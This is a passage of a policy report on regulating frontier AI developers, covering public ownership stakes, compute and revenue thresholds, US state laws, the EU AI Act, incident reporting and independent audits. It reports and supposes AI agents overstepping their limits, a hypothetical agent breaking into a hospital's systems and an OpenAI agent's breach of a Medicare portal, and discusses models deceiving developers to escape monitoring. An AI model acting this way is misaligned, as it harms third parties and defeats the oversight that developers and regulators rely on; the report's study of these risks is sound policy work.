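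General Motors is a closer precedent for a stake in a private company. The US Treasury owned about 61% of the carmaker after its rescue in 2009 and sold its last shares in December 2013. Two months later GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch, which a compensation fund eventually linked to 124 deaths. The road safety agency had considered investigating in 2007, before the government owned any of GM, and again in 2010, when the government was the main owner. It decided against it both times, so the 2010 decision does not by itself show that government ownership made the agency more lenient.

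Officials in Wuhan gave Baidu unusual freedom to run driverless taxis because they wanted the industry in their city, even though the state had no shares in the company. Governments can regulate a company leniently for the sake of jobs, tax revenue, national prestige or military advantage, whether or not they own shares in it.

Defenders of public stakes reply that ownership earns the public a return and gives the government information. The Intel stake supports the first claim, at least while chip shares are high. The second claim is much weaker. There is no public evidence that the Treasury learned of GM's ignition fault in the more than four years it owned shares in the company, although some of GM's engineers had known of it for longer. Shareholders receive financial reports, and even a director hears mainly what managers choose to pass on. A government that wants to know about break-ins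 can require developers to report them without buying a stake.

Kalash proposes that an independent public fund hold the shares, separate from the ministry that regulates or buys AI, with its votes capped or suspended. Norway similarly owns 67% of the oil company Equinor, while a separate agency inspects offshore safety. But separation takes away most of the fund's influence over safety, which Sanders wants it to have. A passive owner can share the profits with little conflict of interest, but if it steps in to slow a developer down, it then has to judge its own decisions.

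## Laws keyed to models, computing power or revenue

A government that wants every kind of company to report break-ins by its AI models has to base the duty on something other than legal form, such as the computing power used to train a model, the developer's revenue or its spending on research. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet then have the same duties, and a developer can't escape them by staying private or changing its charter. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws of this kind since 2024.

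### Three triggers and how they misfire

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American laws usually set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips would take about four months to perform that many, which would cost roughly $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. Developers plan their training runs in advance, so they know before they start whether the law will apply.

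A compute trigger can miss capable models. A common estimate of training compute is six operations for each fragment of text in the training data, multiplied by the number of parameters the model uses per fragment. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters per fragment and 14.8 trillion fragments, so its main training run took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a thirtieth of the threshold. The reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it a month later performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available. A fixed threshold also catches more models as chips get cheaper. If prices halved every two years, a run that costs $140 million today would cost about $9 million in eight years, and many ordinary companies could afford it.

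A revenue threshold exempts small companies and uses a figure that accountants already calculate, but a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it sells anything. In April 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, at $32 billion although it had no product. A threshold based on the previous year's revenue can also lag behind a company's growth. If the threshold is $500 million, a developer that earns $400 million in 2026 and $5 billion in 2027 does not fall under the law until 2028.

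Research spending rises before revenue does, and a law keyed to it would cover a company that trains many small models as well as one that trains a single large model. However, the amount a company reports depends on accounting choices. A developer might spend $1.6 billion on chips and use them half the time for research and half the time to serve customers. It could report either $800 million or $1.6 billion of research spending, depending on how the law treats shared equipment.

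Five imaginary developers illustrate the differences, with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations, $500 million in revenue and $1 billion in research spending.

| Developer | Largest training run (operations) | Yearly revenue | Yearly AI research spending | Triggers met |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Established laboratory | 5 × 10²⁶ | $30 billion | $20 billion | All three |
| Laboratory without a product | 2 × 10²⁶ | None | $3 billion | Compute, spending |
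| Company that combines many small models | 6 × 10²⁵ | $2 billion | $4 billion | Revenue, spending |
| Low-cost laboratory just behind the leaders | 5 × 10²⁴ | $100 million | $300 million | None |
| Supermarket chain with a shopping assistant | 10²² | $40 billion | $50 million | Revenue |

Lawmakers can combine triggers to avoid absurd results. The American state laws impose their full duties only on developers that pass both the compute and revenue thresholds, which excludes a supermarket that has high revenue but trains no large models. However, a laboratory that trains a large model but has no product to sell faces only lighter duties, and a company with many small models faces none.

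### Regulating the developer as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made the fullest case for regulating AI developers based on their spending, in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. They argued that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their sample wording would cover any individual or entity that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. They expected frontier regulation to concern five to ten American companies.

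California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill, relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training and later added a test of $100 million in compute costs. The threshold was based on the assumption that training compute was the main source of a model's abilities. Shortly after the governor vetoed the bill, OpenAI released o1, which performed better when it used more computing power after training to answer each question. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold.

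Training compute is hard to count because developers use models to generate training data, restart failed runs, and may eventually let models keep learning while customers use them. A regulator has to decide how much of this computation to count, and companies near the threshold have a reason to argue for the lowest figure.

Ball and Ramakrishnan's more important argument is that some dangers do not come from any one model. For example, a developer might guard a powerful algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, fail to vet an employee who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. A law about the properties of models would not cover any of this. They compare AI developers with banks, where a failure in the firm's processes can suddenly make a safe product risky, and contrast them with drug makers, whose products rarely become more dangerous after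 leaving the factory.

A developer-level law also removes the need to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. Companies constantly adjust models and combine them with other software. A covered developer could report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and report major decisions between those reports, instead of filing a report for each "new" model. This would suit the hospital case because the duty could cover an agent in testing that the company never intended to release.

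One objection is that a company could avoid the limit by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Five subsidiaries that each spent $900 million would all stay below it, while the group spent $4.5 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and employment law already treat companies under common control as one, and that evasion would be obvious in such a small industry. That seems right for companies that publish their accounts, but less certain for private ones, whose research budgets outsiders cannot see. The regulator would therefore need power to demand their financial records.

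The proposal handles cheap but dangerous models less well. If a developer can match last year's best model for $300 million, a $1 billion threshold does not cover that developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for serious risks from developers behind the frontier. They still want special rules for the largest developers, since those developers are likely to encounter new dangers first. Their claim that a spending threshold would need few updates also looks optimistic, because spending has grown so quickly that a threshold covering only a handful of companies in 2025 could soon cover many more.

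Lawmakers could instead regulate any model that proves dangerous in tests, whatever compute or money is involved, but Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this would give developers a reason not to look for danger. They also consider a mixed design, in which a large training run triggers duties covering the whole company, and call it a possible intermediate step. California adopted a similar design less than three months after their paper appeared.

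### The four laws compared

California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December and an amended version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The original New York act was triggered by computing power and a compute cost of $100 million. The amendment replaced the cost test with California's revenue threshold. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final act left out the audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes that law as going significantly further because it requires annual audits.

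The EU's AI Act sets two levels of duty for general-purpose models. Commission guidance treats about 10²³ operations as a sign that a model is general-purpose, so the act covers many more developers than the American laws do. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes above 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold on other grounds, so a developer like DeepSeek isn't automatically exempt.

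| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, general-purpose models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Over 10²⁶ operations; full duties also require over $500 million in yearly revenue | As California, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | As California | Putting a general-purpose model on the EU market; more duties if it has systemic risk |
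| Main duties | Publish and follow a safety framework; report on new models; send the state summaries of risks from internal use | As California, plus a statement naming major owners | As New York | Documentation and a copyright policy; for systemic risk, also testing, risk reduction and security |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code |
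| Whistleblower protection | For staff who handle serious risks | None in the act | For staff who handle serious risks | Under the EU's whistleblower directive |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly | No general yearly audit |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | As New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
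| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits in 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if a reportable incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU dates come from the European Commission (2025). According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), later amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the act's separate duties for high-risk AI systems but did not change the dates for general-purpose models.

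The American laws regulate more of a developer's conduct than their compute trigger suggests. SB 53, included in AGORA's database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer's framework to cover internal governance, security and the danger of a model evading oversight inside the company. The developer must follow its own framework, so the state can penalise it for breaking a safety promise. It must also avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, a rule that, unlike securities fraud law, applies even if nobody has bought shares.

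Companies write these promises themselves, so they can keep them vague. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the developer approaches each subject but sets no level of risk at which the developer must stop. A developer that promises only "appropriate safeguards" probably can't break its commitment, as it could if it had committed to a precise test. New York requires the description to be "in detail", which helps a little.

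Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal whistleblowing channel, with monthly updates to the employee and quarterly summaries for directors, as California's act already did. The channel therefore doesn't give Illinois stronger whistleblower protection than California, contrary to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York also offers more protection than the table suggests, since its general employment law covers workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

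New York and Illinois have stricter ownership disclosure rules for private developers than for listed ones. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large privately held developer must name everyone who owns at least 5% of it or has done so in the past five years, while a listed developer must name only owners of at least 50%. The stricter rule gives the state some of the ownership information that investors in listed companies already get. The act is hard to apply to Anthropic, because its founders hold most of the general votes but few of the shares, and the act does not specify whether a 50% "interest" includes votes.

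The penalties differ greatly in size. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes, and a fine of 3% of a year's revenue at that rate would be about $2 billion. The American fines also apply only to large developers. A laboratory above the compute threshold with $400 million in revenue must report serious incidents in all three states, but the penalty sections do not allow a fine if it fails to report them.

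### Who falls outside the definitions

The state laws cover both listed and unlisted companies, but not government developers. Each applies to a "person" who trains a frontier model. New York's definition of "person" lists individuals, companies and other bodies, and ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses almost the same words, so neither law covers a military unit or government laboratory. States couldn't regulate a federal laboratory in any case, because the US Constitution bars them from controlling federal operations.

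The definitions are less clear about state-owned companies. Both include companies, but the phrase "any *other* nongovernmental organization" suggests that everything earlier in the list must be nongovernmental too. A wholly state-owned company such as Humain could argue that it is part of a government. China Telecom, which is publicly listed and has private shareholders, would have a weaker argument, and a company that is 5% state-owned would have almost none.

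SB 53 does not define "person". California courts often read such general words to exclude public bodies if including them would interfere with government powers. In 2006 the California Supreme Court held that public school districts were not "persons" who could be sued under the state's false claims law. The University of California, a state institution, could similarly argue that SB 53 does not cover it, but it is uncertain whether a court would agree.

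The states treat universities differently. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research. It also exempts Empire AI, a state-backed research computing consortium. California and Illinois have no such exemption. Stanford or the University of Chicago would count as a large developer if it trained a frontier model, because the revenue test counts all income, including tuition. The University of Illinois, a public body, would probably have no duties under the law if it trained the same model.

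The EU Act covers public bodies much more clearly. Its definition of a provider, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, includes any "public authority, agency or other body" that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the market, even free of charge. However, supplying a model counts only if done "in the course of a commercial activity". The Act therefore plainly covers a public laboratory that sells access to its model, but it may not cover one that publishes a model purely for research. It separately excludes models that a body develops and uses only for scientific research.

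The act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever the type of organisation. In the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the defence exclusion mentions only AI systems, while the research exclusion mentions both systems and models. On a literal reading, a company that sold a general-purpose model only to European armies might still have duties for the model. However, a broader clause protects member states' control over national security, and an army that trains a model for its own use does not put it on the market.

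The word "exclusively" narrows the exclusion, so a developer that sells the same model to the public and to a defence ministry remains covered. According to an essay on Verfassungsblog, a site for constitutional lawyers, national security is hard to separate from public security, which EU law does regulate. A police force's use of a model against terrorism could count as either.

The European Commission can fine public bodies under the EU rules for general-purpose models. Its *Article 101* page lists no exception for them, although a different article lets each member state decide how far its own authorities can fine public bodies. A laboratory with no turnover would face a maximum fine of €15 million. If the laboratory belonged to a foreign state, the Commission might have to deal with sovereign immunity before it could collect the fine.

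These gaps matter less today than the wording suggests, at least for known civilian laboratories. By the same calculation as for DeepSeek, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon 180B took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and Switzerland's largest Apertus model took about 6.3 × 10²⁴. Both figures are below the EU's systemic-risk threshold and far below the American one, so neither model would face the strictest duties even if a private company had trained it. Nobody outside government can make the same calculation for secret military models.

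### The hospital case under the four laws

Suppose the developer whose agent broke into the hospital meets every threshold in the three state laws. The agent opened patient records but injured nobody, and the company fixed the fault the same day. None of the laws would normally require the company to report the incident.

All three define a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights and a death or injury results; a catastrophic risk causes harm; the developer loses control of a model and a death or injury results; or a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Opening patient records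 meets none of these definitions.

If the agent shuts down the hospital's systems and a patient is injured because treatment comes late, however, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control, within 15 days in California or 72 hours in the other two states. The laws do not define "loss of control", so the developer might still argue that it never lost control, for example because the agent was told to attack a practice target and attacked a real one by mistake.

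Of the four definitions of a reportable incident, only the one covering deception can apply before anyone is hurt. The break-in could meet it only if the agent disguised its activity to get past the developer's monitoring and the deception materially increased catastrophic risk. The other three definitions require harm to have happened. This weakens the 24-hour rule for emergencies, which applies only to incidents that already meet one of the definitions. A developer that knows its agent is inside an intensive care unit's computers may therefore have no duty under these laws until a patient is injured.

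The hospital might not learn of the incident even after someone reports it. Emergency reports go to an appropriate authority, such as the police, and other reports go to a state office. The states exempt the reports from public records laws. Officials may share reports with other parts of government, but no provision requires them to tell the victim.

Laws in California and Illinois protect an engineer who works on serious risks and tells the state attorney general or a federal authority about them, if the engineer reasonably believes that the company has broken the state's act or that a catastrophic risk poses a substantial danger. Neither law protects an engineer who calls the hospital. The company's safety framework might help more. If a large developer's framework promised to notify affected outsiders, the developer would risk a fine by staying silent.

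EU law has a better definition for this case. A "serious incident" includes a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights, as well as serious harm to health or property. Opening the hospital's patient records could well qualify if the hospital is in Munich, because EU law protects personal data, but probably wouldn't if it is in Ohio and nobody is hurt.

But the act generally excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the act defines as a temporary and deliberate trial of a system for its intended purpose. An accidental escape doesn't fit that definition, so whether the duty applies may depend on whether the agent uses a model already on sale. The EU's voluntary code of practice is broader. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the code's incident commitments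 cover the whole life of a model. Under the code, a developer must make a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused.

OpenAI's breach of the Australian Medicare portal shows how little the existing laws require. Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 was in force in June 2026. Because the effects were minor, it would not have required a report unless the agent deceived OpenAI in a dangerous way. Legislators could close this gap by requiring developers to report any unauthorised entry by their models into someone else's systems, and to tell the system's owner within a day or so. Neither requirement would depend on predicting a catastrophe or on who owns the developer.

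### Federal action in June 2026

The US government acted on individual models in June 2026 without a new statute. President Trump issued an executive order calling for a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to their strongest models up to 30 days before release. The order expressly created no licensing requirement. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

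Export-control law lets the department require a licence before anyone sends certain software or technology abroad. Foreigners as well as Americans can use a model offered to the public over the internet, so a restriction on exports can also interrupt sales at home. The power applies to listed and private companies alike. Anthropic had to withdraw the models while it was still an unlisted public benefit corporation.

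Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount in practice to licensing, which requires a company to get permission in advance. A developer that has watched a competitor lose two products for nearly three weeks has a strong reason to seek approval, even if an order describes the process as voluntary.

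The government says developers take part by choice, and this claim has some support. A true licensing law would make release without approval illegal, and the order does not. One forced withdrawal and one limited release are also a small sample from which to infer a system. But the process seems less voluntary if refusing to take part can lead to an export order. The government could settle much of the argument by publishing its criteria, but in November The Information reported, in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), that the government would not.

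The June actions were fast and could stop a release. No state law in the table lets officials stop a release by themselves. The actions were also hard to predict, and hard to challenge because Congress exempted most export-control decisions from ordinary judicial review of agency decisions. A statute could give officials the same power to act quickly but require them to state their reasons, apply the same test to every developer and defend the decision in court. It would also protect the public if a later administration lost interest in testing, because officials can abandon a voluntary framework as easily as they created it.

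### Enforcement and federal override

California does not appear to have announced a penalty under SB 53 in the law's first 11 months. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were meant for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. The dispute illustrates why enforceable promises are valuable and how easily a company can interpret its own promises narrowly.

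Only the attorney general can seek a fine under SB 53, and incident reports are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of public cases is due to compliance, weak enforcement or an absence of incidents that meet the law's definition. From January 2027 the state must publish yearly summaries of the reports without naming companies. In Europe, the Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026 and does not appear to have used it yet.

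Congress could override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a lasting override would need an act of Congress or a court ruling against the state law under existing law. Congress had apparently not passed such an act by early December 2026.

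A draft federal bill from Anthropic became public in October. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), the bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the override wording because it was "not precise enough".

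Companies fairly complain that they may have to report the same incident to several states under different deadlines, even though the definitions are nearly identical. The state laws already partly address this. California and New York may accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, and Illinois may do so if the federal rule also requires equivalent audits. Congress could therefore create a single reporting system without cancelling the state laws.

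A broad override of state laws without equivalent federal duties would hurt the public most where developers are private. Alphabet and Anthropic would still have to report to investors, though those reports reveal little about safety. OpenAI would lose its main American duty to publish safety information, and the federal government could rely only on a voluntary framework and export controls.

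## Independent audits, supervised industry bodies and required safety committees

A law can require every large developer to report break-ins, but officials must still check whether the reports are true and complete. Investors have the same problem with company accounts. Lawmakers and stock exchanges therefore required outside auditors, independent board committees and executives' signatures, and Congress let stockbrokers regulate themselves under the SEC's supervision. Several recent proposals would use these methods to check AI safety at any developer, whether or not its shares are publicly traded.

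### What a safety audit can establish

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for outside audits. Independent experts would check a developer's safety and security claims, using deep access to non-public information. They would examine the whole organisation, including models that only staff use, protection against theft, and how managers make safety decisions. Miles Brundage runs AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes such audits, and several of his co-authors work for groups that already evaluate models, so they have an interest in the proposal.

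Audits differ in how much an auditor has to take on trust. The plan therefore defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Mostly information from the company | A particular system seems to have the properties the company claims | Yes, it matches the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less of the company's word | The company's wider safety practices also seem to match its claims | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
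| AAL-3 | Few untested assumptions about any relevant system or process | The same, with much more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Evidence strong enough to expose deception | The company is not deceiving the auditor about anything important | No |

If the developer in the hospital case left the break-in out of the records it handed over, an AAL-1 auditor who tested the finished model would probably miss it. An AAL-2 auditor who interviewed staff and read governance records would have a fair chance of finding it, unless everyone involved kept quiet. Only an AAL-4 auditor could rule out that the company was hiding something this serious, and nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at that level.

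Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. A developer can change a model within days, so each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse when those conditions no longer apply. The board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report, and the public might get a summary.

### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. According to the report, the models probably could not do much in secret, the misalignment Anthropic knew about would do little harm, and severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely. The report adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent much of the remaining harm.

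METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had probably been low in July, though they called this their best guess. They based it mainly on the models' limited abilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

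These findings show the value of an outside review, since someone who read only the public report would have overestimated how good the monitoring was. But the reviewers judged the model safe mainly because of its limited abilities, which is little evidence that a more capable successor would be safe.

The review by Jurkovic and colleagues could not establish that the models were well aligned. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they were unlikely to notice anything it left out, and they were not confident that their methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

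METR had better terms for two reports in November. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could tell readers about the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of evidence they cannot see, much as investors trust an auditor who has seen a company's contracts.

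Companies do not need a stock market listing to undergo this kind of review. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise that covered agents used inside Google and Meta, which were part of listed companies, and inside Anthropic and OpenAI, which were then unlisted PBCs. All four took part voluntarily. A government laboratory could also volunteer for such a review, although reviewers would need security clearances to examine a military one.

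### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors check an organisation's own controls and report to its board, so that managers cannot easily suppress what they find. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt this long-established job to AI developers. Their auditors would work at three levels:

1. At the model level, they would check whether dangerous-capability tests are sound and whether filters really block harmful answers.
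2. At the system level, they would check access controls, activity logs, monitoring and the response to incidents.
3. At the governance level, they would check whether warnings reach people with the power to stop a release.

Model audits give the most direct evidence of danger, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release a major model about every 110 days. At that rate, a yearly audit would miss most releases. Governance audits are cheaper and stay valid longer. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in a mixed team, in which an in-house chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and controls who sees the most sensitive material.

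A system-level audit would help most in the hospital case. The auditors could compare the agent's activity logs with the incidents managers had reported to the board, and would notice a break-in missing from those reports. They would then tell the board, which might still decide not to tell the hospital.

Any organisation with a governing body can appoint internal auditors, and many public bodies already have them. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function, but Nasdaq, where Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic are listed, does not. The main weakness is that internal auditors depend on the organisation for their jobs, so a founder who dominates the board can appoint a timid chief auditor or cut the audit budget. The paper is a design study and offers no evidence from a developer that has tried the arrangement.

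### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An outside auditor also has something to lose if the company pays it. Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts, earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* raises this objection to several current AI proposals, under which developers would typically choose and pay the organisations that certify them.

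An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that auditors' dependence on the companies they audit is a serious problem, but one that lawmakers can reduce. Factories there chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors regularly reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really above it. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and three colleagues worked with the state regulator to change the system for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, while other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

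The result may not carry over fully to AI, because it is harder to show that a judgment about misalignment was wrong than to remeasure a chimney's emissions. It still supports assigning and paying auditors centrally over letting each developer hire its own. Brundage and colleagues propose milder safeguards, including disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers, but they also call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They want a body to oversee the auditors, like the board Congress created after Enron to inspect the auditors of listed companies.

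Even an unpaid reviewer can depend on a developer. METR took no money from Anthropic when it assessed the research abilities of Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026), but it relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit the text. A developer that dislikes a review can refuse access next time. Removing that pressure would require a law that gives auditors a right to see the evidence.

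AI Frontiers proposes instead requiring developers to buy liability insurance, because an insurer that underestimates a risk loses its own money. This would suit private companies and PBCs. Insurers could probably learn to price break-ins at hospitals, but they would find it much harder to price a catastrophe that has never happened. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so it has little reason to distinguish a loss that would bankrupt it from one a hundred times larger.

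### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would require outside audits across the United States. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), applies to an "entity" that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and sets heavier duties for two groups.

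| Group | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Outside check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | A yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework |
| Very large developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also continuing assessment by a licensed verifier of whether its safeguards are good enough |

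Private companies, PBCs and listed companies would have the same duties. A developer could pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors, which the bill calls independent verification organisations (IVOs). According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the US Attorney General and participating state attorneys general could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaches of the transparency and reporting rules.

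The bill partly addresses the conflict of interest that arises when developers pay their verifiers. An IVO would lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, unless it had reported the fault and the developer had failed to fix it. That gives a verifier a strong reason to report faults. But there would be only a few very large developers, so a verifier might have one or two big clients and could hardly afford to lose one.

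The bill's test of adequate safeguards is more worrying. A model passes if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. On a simple reading, that is a weaker standard than most people would want for a nuclear power station. A model expected to bring $200 billion in benefits could pass with a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, because the expected damage is only $100 billion.

The bill would help the hospital more than the state laws do. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, whereas the three state laws require a death or injury. The developer would probably have to report the break-in if the agent had escaped its control. The report would go to the Under Secretary and to state attorneys general who had asked for such reports, so the hospital would probably depend on one of them to pass on the warning.

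State laboratories would mostly escape the audits. A developer counts as large only if it meets both financial tests, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not need an auditor. The bill also excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, doubts that there are enough auditors. Its paper *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that no independent private market for this work exists yet, so the government should do it first and gradually hand it over to firms it has approved. This is a fair criticism of the timetable, since large developers would need an auditor within about a year after the bill becomes law. But the government would need to hire the same scarce experts, and ministries rarely pay as much as developers do.

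The bill would also create what the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte calls a uniform national standard, to prevent a patchwork of state rules. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. If the final law displaced Illinois's audit duty, the public would gain wider coverage but lose a rule already enacted. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the bill.

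The FRONTIER Act's prospects are poor for now. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of the 11 had reached the House floor, and the House does not appear to have voted on the act since. Like Sanders's bill for a public stake in AI companies, the act will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

### Certification in exchange for legal protection

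Some states have considered a voluntary version, following a proposal in Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under the proposal, governments would authorise several private bodies to certify developers. A developer that chose to join and met a body's standards would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of its models. Ball expects competition between these bodies to keep their standards current in a way that a single government regulator could not.

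California's SB 813 would have let developers earn protection from liability by meeting the standards of a private organisation accredited by the attorney general. AI Frontiers reports that the bill failed in the 2026 session. Connecticut passed a more cautious version that spring. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs) in a multi-year pilot, and their certification will help a company in court but not fully shield it from liability.

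Competition between certifiers could also lower standards, since developers may prefer the least demanding one. Ball includes safeguards against this, but they depend on the government noticing a lax certifier and withdrawing its authority. Under Ball's proposal, the hospital could still sue because no customer misused the agent, but broader legal protection for certified developers could weaken its claim.

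Private companies and PBCs that fear lawsuits have reason to join such a scheme. A state laboratory with sovereign immunity already has much of the protection from lawsuits that the scheme offers, so it would gain little by submitting to a certifier.

### A FINRA for AI

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private nonprofit body that regulates American stockbrokers. Thomas (2026) explains in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* that membership is compulsory and the industry funds FINRA. FINRA writes binding rules for its members, inspects them and punishes those that break the rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must approve new rules and can add to existing ones or cancel them. A member can appeal a punishment to the SEC and then to a federal court.

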